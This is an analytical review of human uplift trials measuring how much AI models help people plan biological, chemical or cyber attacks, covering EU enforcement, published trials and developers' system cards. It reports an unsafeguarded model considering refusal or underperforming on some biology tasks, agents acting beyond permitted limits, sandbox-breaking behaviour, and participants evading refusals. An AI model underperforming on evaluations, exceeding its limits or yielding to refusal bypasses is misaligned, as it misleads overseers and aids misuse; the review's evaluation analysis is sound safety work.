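New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to bring it closer to the California law. It also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and reporting, and does not require uplift trials. Under Illinois's SB 315, or any state law that relies on auditors, whether a missing uplift trial matters depends on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a trial would matter only if the framework promised one, but an auditor who must judge whether the testing was good enough could object that a trial was missing.

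### Official guidance

Government bodies have described uplift trials without making them compulsory. The UK's AI Security Institute includes them among its evaluation methods, but the institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the Code noted in their statement. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, defines human uplift studies much as researchers do, by comparison with a "status quo" such as internet access. The definition helps people use the term consistently, but it does not give developers a protocol to follow. In the United States, the standards agency NIST's guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, is voluntary, so even a firm recommendation there would not create a legal duty, though it could help to show that experts recognise a method.

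### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so what a developer must show now depends on the model's release date.

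The AI Office sent its first requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Questions about external evaluations could reveal whether a developer has run an uplift trial, but they don't require the developer to run one.

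In October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and the requests did not in themselves establish a breach. Arab 48 describes replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, but Mondaq links that number to a separate set of requests about copyright and summaries of training data. The number of companies that had to answer safety questions may therefore be much smaller. The Commission had announced no decision on which evaluation methods Article 55 requires.

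The European Commission's public warnings so far have been about AI agents acting without permission, not about what people could do with a model's help. On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits, a Commission spokesperson said that providers had to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

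The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model if the provider gives it too little information. The Commission could in principle use that power to arrange an uplift trial, though a secure computing environment is better suited to automated tests and red-teaming.

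Guidance may come before any decision. Arab 48 reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed to recommendations from a scientific panel of 60 experts and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. Developers could learn from such guidance when the AI Office expects an uplift trial, and Article 55 would not have to change.

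## What did published trials on planning and written tasks find?

Published trials have produced widely different results. In January 2024, RAND found that teams with an AI model planned a biological attack no better than teams with only the internet. That month, OpenAI found small gains from its model GPT-4 on written tasks. In February 2026, researchers at Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that AI models made novices several times as accurate.

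The two trials from 2024 tested models from 2023, which newer models have long since surpassed, so they are poor evidence of what current models can do. They are still worth studying closely because they show how little a small trial can rule out when it finds no significant effect.

### RAND's twelve teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote a plan. The main comparison had twelve teams, three for each of four invented scenarios that specified the attackers' aims and resources. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model labelled LLM A, and one also had a model labelled LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random and did not name the models, both available in summer 2023.

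RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well, so this was not a trial on novices. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), with four judging the biology and four judging the operation. They met for two days, explained their highest and lowest scores to each other, and then gave their final scores. RAND multiplied the biology and operation scores and took the square root. A plan with a 9 for its operation and a 1 for its biology therefore gets a 3, instead of the 5 that a simple average would give. The lower score is more sensible because an attack fails if either its biology or its operation fails.

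The plans written with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and those written with a model scored 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored high enough for RAND to call it satisfactory.

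The scores RAND published are consistent with the models having an effect of anywhere from about −1.2 to +0.8 points (95% confidence interval). Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of roughly 1.0 point, but that is about the smallest observed difference that would have reached significance. If the models had added a full point to the average plan, a trial of this size would have missed it about half the time. The researchers estimated that detecting an effect as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large.

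The composition of the teams probably made more difference than the models did. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The other added team was skilled at getting around a model's refusals, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. But only four experts scored that plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it below the best plan in the main comparison. The team's chat logs also showed that it succeeded mostly by carefully reading the academic literature. With only one team for each combination of scenario and tool, such differences between teams can easily hide a modest effect of the model.

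LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. LLM B refused less often, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought using it might have slowed them down. All the teams received a short introduction to using a model, including advice on getting around refusals, but RAND did not test a version without safeguards. The trial therefore gives a rough measure of how much an ordinary chatbot helped in 2023, but much less evidence of what the underlying models could have contributed.

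In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the limits of such studies, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. That conclusion is too strong for a trial with twelve teams. RAND is more careful in places, and writes in the report that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". It also claims that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities. The best support for that claim is that all the plans scored low and that the researchers found no critical information in the chat logs that gave the teams with a model a real advantage. The non-significant difference between teams with and without a model adds very little support.

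RAND's next well-known paper on the subject, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), came to the opposite conclusion about newer models.

### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 participants worked individually rather than in teams. Half were biologists with a PhD and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use both GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet.

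The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks concerned different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Participants had up to five hours for all five tasks, and most finished in about three hours.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and they worked under supervision at a secure site where they had to give up their phones. The students used the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or run code.

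A specialist in biological risk, who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they contained the key steps), completeness (whether they contained the necessary details) and innovation. A second expert checked the scores. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 had no clear effect on innovation, the time people took or how difficult they found the tasks. OpenAI called the results "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

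A gain of 0.88 is hard to interpret in practice. Participants who missed an early step received no points for more advanced ones, so correcting a single early mistake could raise a score by several points. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it treated as a level of concern. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 reached that level, but again the differences were not significant. The gain in completeness may partly reflect writing style, since language models produce long, detailed answers, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down.

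The experts seem to have gained more than the students, which would be surprising if models mainly helped beginners. But the experts had the version that didn't refuse, so the difference could be due to their training, the model version, or both. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

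### Was OpenAI's result significant?

In a footnote, OpenAI says the gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction for multiple comparisons. Whether the effect counts as significant therefore depends on a choice of analysis that reasonable statisticians could make differently.

OpenAI compared the arms on each measure, for each task and in each group. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 comparisons. If a model helped nobody, 50 independent tests at a threshold of p < 0.05 would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 comparisons, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.001.

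This makes false alarms rare but real effects very hard to detect. With 25 people in each arm and a threshold of 0.05, a test like OpenAI's has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is already large. With a threshold of 0.001, the effect would have to be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when measures are related, as they are here, since someone who writes an accurate answer will often write a complete one too.

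OpenAI questioned whether this kind of study should follow the usual practice of guarding mainly against false positives. A developer that uses a trial as a warning system should worry more about missing a real effect, because a false alarm might lead to some extra testing, while a missed warning could contribute to an attack. This is a good argument for a more lenient threshold, but the developer needs to choose that threshold before it sees the data. Otherwise it can find an analysis that gives the answer it prefers, which will usually be that its model is safe.

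So the footnote deserves full weight only if total accuracy was the planned main outcome. OpenAI's tests were also one-sided, meaning they looked only for improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. A one-sided p-value of 0.04 would be 0.08 in the more common two-sided test. On balance, the trial provides some evidence that GPT-4 without refusals helped experts a little in finding and writing up information, and very little evidence either way about students. It can't show that GPT-4 was harmless. OpenAI's expectations changed as its models improved. In June 2025, less than a year and a half later, its executives expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025).

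### Novices with the models of 2025

Zhang and colleagues let participants in the treatment arm use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. This is more realistic than restricting people to one chatbot, since an attacker could also compare several. But these models all date from the first half of 2025, so even this trial no longer covers the most capable ones.

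Six of the eight task sets consisted of questions, mostly about biology and laboratory problems, and the other two consisted of longer coding tasks. Participants had 90 minutes for most of the questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. The paper features the 13-hour figure prominently, but it applies only to a single virology task, which was also the only task set on which the models gave no advantage.

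Ten participants without a scientific background answered the questions, and 47 with a technical background did the coding. Going by the number of tasks and the number of people assigned to each, the first group made nearly 400 attempts and the second about 60. The main result therefore depends heavily on ten people. Although each served as their own comparison, it is hard to say whether another ten novices would have gained as much.

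Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the long virology task, novices without models scored 58% and those with them scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so participants had to understand the source but didn't have to find it. Much of the models' value may therefore lie in finding the right information. But the result is weak evidence, because only 15 people attempted the task and the instructions accidentally left out a required part of the last question.

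In the paper, novices with models outscored experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four task sets with expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. With another hour, the experts might well have done better. The result is still remarkable, but it shows only that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match a hurried expert on written questions.

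Models alone sometimes scored much higher than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25% and models alone 49%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 42% and 61%. Many participants would have done better if they had copied the model's answer. Most of them tried to check what the models told them, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may reject the right one. The measured uplift therefore probably understates how much the same models could help someone who had learned to use them.

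The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This result is weak evidence that people add something to what the models can do, because a few participants found questions from the test online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

### What the trial shows about safeguards

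Zhang and colleagues also state in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the 89.6% are simply the participants whose notes after each task did not mention trouble with safeguards, as labelled by an AI model. The questions that prompted these notes asked when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but did not specifically ask about refusals, so someone who got around a refusal might not have mentioned it.

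*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI models, also objects that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger any safeguards. This is partly right. When the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the requests, so safeguards did respond to a task that looked dangerous. But the post is wrong to treat that task as the only sensitive one, because the models sometimes refused on other task sets too. The trial gives some reason to doubt that safeguards stop people from getting help with sensitive biology questions, but it was not designed to test safeguards.

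### Does the low starting point inflate the result?

The main criticism in *Novice Uplift?* is that the figure of 4.16 is unimpressive given the accuracies behind it. Novices' accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so they were still wrong most of the time.

The headline figure of 4.16 does appear to overstate the gain, for a reason the post does not mention. Zhang and colleagues describe their interval as one for an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and an accuracy of 17% means odds of 17 to 83, or about 0.205. The ratio of these odds is 3.9, and unrounded accuracies could easily bring it to 4.16. But the ratio of the accuracies themselves is only 17 divided by 5, or 3.4, so novices with models were probably about three and a half times as accurate as novices without them, not more than four times.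 If novices without models get 5% right, the interval's odds ratios of 2.63 and 6.87 correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27% with models, so even the low end is more than double the accuracy of the control arm.

The post is also right that ratios favour a low starting point. A gain of 12 percentage points multiplies accuracy by 3.4 if it starts from 5%, but only by 1.24 if it starts from 50%. If this were the whole explanation, however, the gains in percentage points would be small, and on several task sets they were large:

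| Task | Internet only | With models | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The overall figure of 17% is an estimate from a statistical model, not the share of questions that assisted novices answered correctly. Their average score was at least 25% on most task sets. The estimate is probably lower because such models estimate accuracy on a typical question, while a few easy questions can raise a plain average.

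Low scores don't necessarily mean low ability. Several of the tests asked participants to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Even experts got only 22% of the virology questions and 31% of the pathogen questions right under this rule. Zhang and colleagues also tried a measure that gives partial credit, and the novices with models did better on that too.

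The criticism therefore applies to the headline but not to the finding. The models helped novices a great deal on most of these tests, whether the improvement is measured in ratios or percentage points. The post is right that a large improvement in test scores is not the same as the ability to carry out an attack. Someone who answers a quarter or even half of the questions correctly will make many mistakes, and one mistake may be enough to ruin a long project.

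### Why did the results change between 2024 and 2026?

Across the three trials, uplift appears to rise from none to a little to a lot. Better models probably explain a large part of that rise, but almost everything else about the trials changed too.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 researchers in 12 teams | 50 experts and 50 students | 57 novices |
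| Models | Two unnamed models from 2023 | GPT-4 without tools | Several models from 2025, some with web search |
| Refusals | Frequent with one model | Removed for experts only | Safeguards on, few complaints |
| Time | Up to 80 hours per person | Up to 5 hours for five tasks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Task | Write a plan | Answer five research questions | Answer test questions or write code |
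| Scoring | Expert judgement, 1 to 9 | Marking scheme, 1 to 10 | Mostly right or wrong |
| Effect of model | −0.22 points | +0.88 points (experts), +0.25 (students) | Accuracy from about 5% to 17% |

The generous time limits of the 2026 trial don't explain the gap well, although *Novice Uplift?* suggests they explain it better than the models' abilities do. RAND's participants had far more time than anyone in the 2026 trial and showed no uplift, and the 13-hour task showed none either. Extra time may still help people get more out of a good model. On most task sets, the scores of novices with models rose as they kept working, while the control arm's scores hardly moved.

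A larger trial gives a more precise estimate of an effect but does not make the effect larger. If OpenAI had recruited 1,000 people, it might have found the same gain of 0.88 points among experts and been able to call it statistically significant. The 2024 trials were inconclusive because their samples were small, and the true effects could have been larger or smaller than the ones observed.

The type of task is a more serious alternative to the models as an explanation for the different results. Test questions have a definite answer, and developers routinely measure and improve their models on questions like these. RAND's teams had to choose a goal, weigh many options and produce a coherent plan, and a good answer to any one question helps only slightly with that. Scoring adds to the difference, because a correct answer counts fully in a test but may hardly change an expert's opinion of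 a plan that has serious flaws elsewhere. It is quite possible that RAND's method would have found little uplift even with the models of 2025, or that GPT-4 would have produced substantial uplift on the questions used in 2026.

The trials can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of tasks that were easier for a model to help with, because both changed at once. In OpenAI's trial, only the experts had a version without safeguards, so the effects of refusals and expertise can't be separated either. It is also unclear how much of the larger uplift in 2026 arose because the participants knew so little biology and had more to gain. To find out, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving one group of novices GPT-4 and another a newer model, and setting both the same questions. None of the three trials compared an old model with a new one this way.

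## What have developers' own pre-release trials shown?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how much it and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 helped people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. This is some evidence that better models explain part of the rise in uplift since 2024, although each group had only about nine members.

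Anthropic has since switched to trials with PhD holders, in equally small groups. The models improved participants' work, but graders still found serious gaps in the plans in every biology trial from Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's September 2026 report on that model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes no trial with a control arm.

### The trial before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. In the card for Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write their plans. The participants were outside contractors from SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The people with Claude had a version without safeguards and could use its research tools, but they got no advice on how to use it. Every participant made critical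 mistakes.

In its own threat analysis, Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70 times and Opus 4's was 2.53 times, both below 2.8. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, but it called Opus 4's result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) was Anthropic's category for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The company released Opus 4 with that level's protections, which included measures to stop the model from assisting with certain weapons-related tasks.

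The trial's small size supports this caution. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's score of 63% would have given a ratio of 2.86, just above the threshold of 2.8. That three-point difference could easily result from who happened to be in the control group. Anthropic reports each of these two averages as "± 13%" without explaining the figure. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, with the threshold well inside it. On the same assumptions, the interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.1 to 2.5, which is below the threshold, so treating the two models differently was reasonable.

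The upper threshold was impossible to reach in this trial. Since the control group scored 25%, even a perfect score with the model would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, because the largest possible gain was 75 points. The trial could therefore show that uplift was low enough to accept, but not that it was high enough for Anthropic to call the risk significant.

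That would be a serious flaw if Anthropic had needed proof of danger before acting. But its policy was to apply stricter safeguards unless it could rule out the dangerous level of capability, so uncertainty was enough to require them. A small, inconclusive trial like RAND's is reassuring only to someone who starts by assuming the model is safe.

Anthropic also based the decision on evidence other than the trial. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, and the model scored 0.83 on an automated virology task, above Anthropic's upper threshold of 0.80. In its announcement, quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), Anthropic called the measures "precautionary and provisional" and pointed to the model's growing knowledge. It is impossible to tell what Anthropic would have done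 based on the ratio of 2.53 alone.

Outsiders also can't tell why 2.8 is acceptable, because Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation behind it in the card. Anthropic writes that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. It considers the threshold cautious because written plans leave out practical obstacles such as laboratory skill and access to materials. A gain of 2.8 times on paper would then probably mean a smaller gain in practice. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

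### Trials on people with PhDs

Once Anthropic protected its models as if they could help novices, another novice trial would have changed little, so it next asked whether the models could help people who already knew a lot of biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology trial for the next level, ASL-4. That level concerned help for state weapons programmes. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a trial on creative biology. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, but Anthropic did not release it to the public. Mythos 5 came in June, with a version for general use called Claude Fable 5.

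| Model and task | People with the model | People with only the internet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 10 | 11 | 5.6 critical failures on average |
| Opus 4.6, virology protocol | 10 | 6 | 6.6 critical failures on average |
| Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 | The same 6 | 4.3 critical failures on average |
| Mythos Preview, attack scenario | 10 | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
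| Mythos 5, attack scenario | 15, in teams of 3 | None described | Critical gaps in every plan |
| Mythos 5, chemistry | 7 | 3 | "Significant uplift", no scores |

In the virology trial, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult task that scientists had already published. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", and failing any one of them meant the whole procedure would fail. Anthropic reports in the card for Mythos Preview (2026) that participants with the model wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

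The reported average scores were 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.7. The reported ratio for the older Opus 4.5 was higher, at 1.97, even though people with Mythos Preview made fewer critical mistakes. The ratios are hard to compare because the two models had separate control groups, and a stronger control group lowers the ratio. The Opus 4.5 participants also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the others had three. These differences and the small groups may also explain why people using Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people using Opus 4.5.

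For this trial, Anthropic replaced the ratio with a threshold based on mistakes. It would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. This threshold is cautious in one respect. Even one critical failure makes a protocol unworkable, so the group could have met the threshold before anyone had written a usable protocol.

In another respect, the threshold isn't cautious at all, because it applies to the average number of critical failures. Suppose one of the 12 participants had written a protocol with no critical failures and the other 11 had made five each. The average would be about 4.6, far above the threshold, so the result would not count as notable. But the trial is meant to detect whether a biologist could produce a working protocol, and the failures of 11 other people don't make that protocol less dangerous. Anthropic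 also reports the best result, which shows that this didn't happen.

The threshold for the other Mythos Preview trial avoids this problem. Ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to develop a scenario for a catastrophic biological attack. The threshold would have been met if outside graders had judged even one plan both substantially uplifted and credible to carry out, but no plan met both conditions. Anthropic describes no group that worked without the model, so the graders had to judge how much the model had contributed. The trial is therefore more an expert assessment than a measurement of uplift, although Anthropic calls it an uplift trial.

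Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the virology task without a human participant. In five runs, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the people who used it. Five runs on one task are not enough to establish a pattern, but if it holds, developers could learn much of what they would learn from a written trial by running the model alone, which is faster and cheaper.

### Ten chemists and a tabletop exercise

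For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet. It reports that the model gave "significant uplift" over the control group, but provides neither the scores nor a statistical test. With groups this small, a standard two-sided rank test would reach significance only if the chemist with the model did better in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings between the two groups. That may have happened, but "significant" may also just mean "large".

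The strongest sign of danger came from a different kind of study. Anthropic and Frontier Design, an outside group, paired six biologists with skilled language model users and asked them to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams, which suggested that Mythos 5 could make up for missing specialist knowledge.

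Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift directly. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody did the work without AI to test that estimate. The comparison between specialists and generalists is more informative, but it rests on three teams of each kind. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Both results are consistent with the model narrowing the gap between specialists and generalists, but neither is precise enough to show by how much.

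### What Anthropic did near the next threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped using safety levels as its thresholds and introduced two categories for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers giving people with basic technical training significant help in making known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons and more capable attackers.

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. At first, a model met it if it could "significantly help" capable attackers to develop weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. Under the new definition, a model must be able to replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise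 need.

The new wording describes a clearer danger, since almost any useful research tool gives experts some help. But Anthropic chose it after its models had arguably met the old definition, and a threshold puts less pressure on a company that can redefine it as its models get close. Regulators should therefore compare the definitions as well as the results.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold in the new definition but had not crossed it. The model could combine published knowledge well, but it rarely had original ideas and often went along with a user's bad plan. These conclusions are expert judgements and were not derived from a score. Anthropic still restricted the public version's help with advanced biology and offered the unrestricted version only to vetted users. It had also added safeguards to Opus 4 without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

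If a developer adds safeguards whenever a result is close to the threshold, the exact ratio in any single trial matters less. The trial still matters for the next level up, where the developer hasn't yet accepted the need for safeguards.

### Why the newest cards contain fewer trials

In the card for Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic says it may omit "high-effort" investigations such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. The card still lists "expert red teaming and uplift trials" among its methods, but the human studies it describes are red-teaming by experts, red-teaming by Anthropic's own science fellows and the repeated crop exercise. None of these studies had a comparison group without the model.

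The reason for omitting trials makes sense for a model that is clearly weaker than an earlier one. If people could do little with the stronger model, they can probably do even less with the weaker one. This reasoning is harder to apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as having "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5, because several modest gains can add up to a large one. A developer that always compares a new model with the last one could go a long time without a trial, while the model on sale became increasingly more capable than the one it had tested on people.

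Red-teaming is also an uncertain substitute. Two chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0 out of 4, meaning no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. With three experts, it is hard to know whether the third had a difficult question, used the model badly or was the only one who noticed its mistakes.

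Later that September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again placed the model in CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*.

### Meta's trials and cyberattacks

Meta ran pre-release trials before Anthropic published its result for Opus 4. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one trial on cyberattacks and another on planning chemical and biological attacks, and reports no significant uplift in either.

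In the cyber trial, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices, attempted hacking challenges. They attempted one challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as well. Comparing people with themselves makes good use of a small sample because it removes differences in skill between the two conditions. But since everyone used the model second, practice could have improved their later results or fatigue worsened them. Giving half of them the model first would have dealt with both problems. The novices were also unlikely to be typical, since they worked at Meta.

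In the other trial, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for an attack. Some teams had little relevant training and others a moderate amount. Specialists scored the plans. Meta wrote that it had calculated the sample size it needed, but it didn't report the number of participants or the scores in the paper, so outsiders can't work out how large an effect the trial could have missed. This matters more for Llama 3 than for most models because Meta released the model's weights, so anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model and try to remove its safeguards.

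Uplift trials may be less important for cyberattacks than for biology. A person has to carry out a laboratory protocol, but software can carry out many steps of a cyberattack by itself, so a test of the model alone comes closer to the real threat. In one of Anthropic's recent tests of this kind, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A trial with people would still help show whether a beginner could turn such a finding into an attack.

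### What other developers have reported

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers. It listed Anthropic's Opus 4 trial and no trials at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

"None" probably refers only to the models on offer at the time, since OpenAI and Meta had both published trial results in 2024. If so, both companies had tested earlier models on people but had no such trial listed for their newer, more capable ones. The table gives no reasons, and a company might have run a trial without publishing it. The table is also more than a year old, and these companies have released new models since, so it is weak evidence about what they do today.

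Although it is only a snapshot, it shows that these trials were unusual. Most of what the public knows about pre-release trials on people comes from one company, which chooses which results to publish and how to describe them.

### What can an outsider check?

Anthropic's cards include enough detail for readers to recalculate a ratio and notice that a control group had only three or six members, but they omit the full task instructions, the rubrics and the individual scores. Some of this is reasonable to withhold, because a rubric that lists every critical step of a dangerous procedure would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic also withheld some thresholds and results from the Opus 4 card, but says it shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners.

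The same reasons don't apply to much of the other missing information, because it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic could say whether it assigned participants at random, which is missing from its descriptions of the Opus 4 and Mythos Preview trials. It could also explain its ± figures, publish a confidence interval for each result and register its thresholds before a trial begins.

Outside graders reduce one conflict of interest. Deloitte graded the Opus 4 plans, and external experts graded the attack scenarios for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic still set the thresholds and interpreted the results. Changes to the grading can also affect comparisons over time. Deloitte updated its rubric between the Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 trials. Anthropic rightly restated the older model's uplift as 1.53 under the new rubric, but outsiders can't see how much the change affected the result.

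The tested models may also not have closely matched the released ones. Trials take time, so Anthropic ran those for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on earlier versions without safeguards. It used automated tests to check that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was comparable with the final one. It made no direct comparison for Mythos 5, but expected the two versions to be broadly similar. The version without safeguards also considered refusing, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this hardly affected its conclusions, but any effect would probably make the measured uplift too low.

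An independent team with access to the model could settle some of these doubts by running its own trial. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But outside testing can range from a few days of trying to break the safeguards to a controlled study with hundreds of people, and a list of testers doesn't show which took place.

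## What happened when trials moved into the laboratory?

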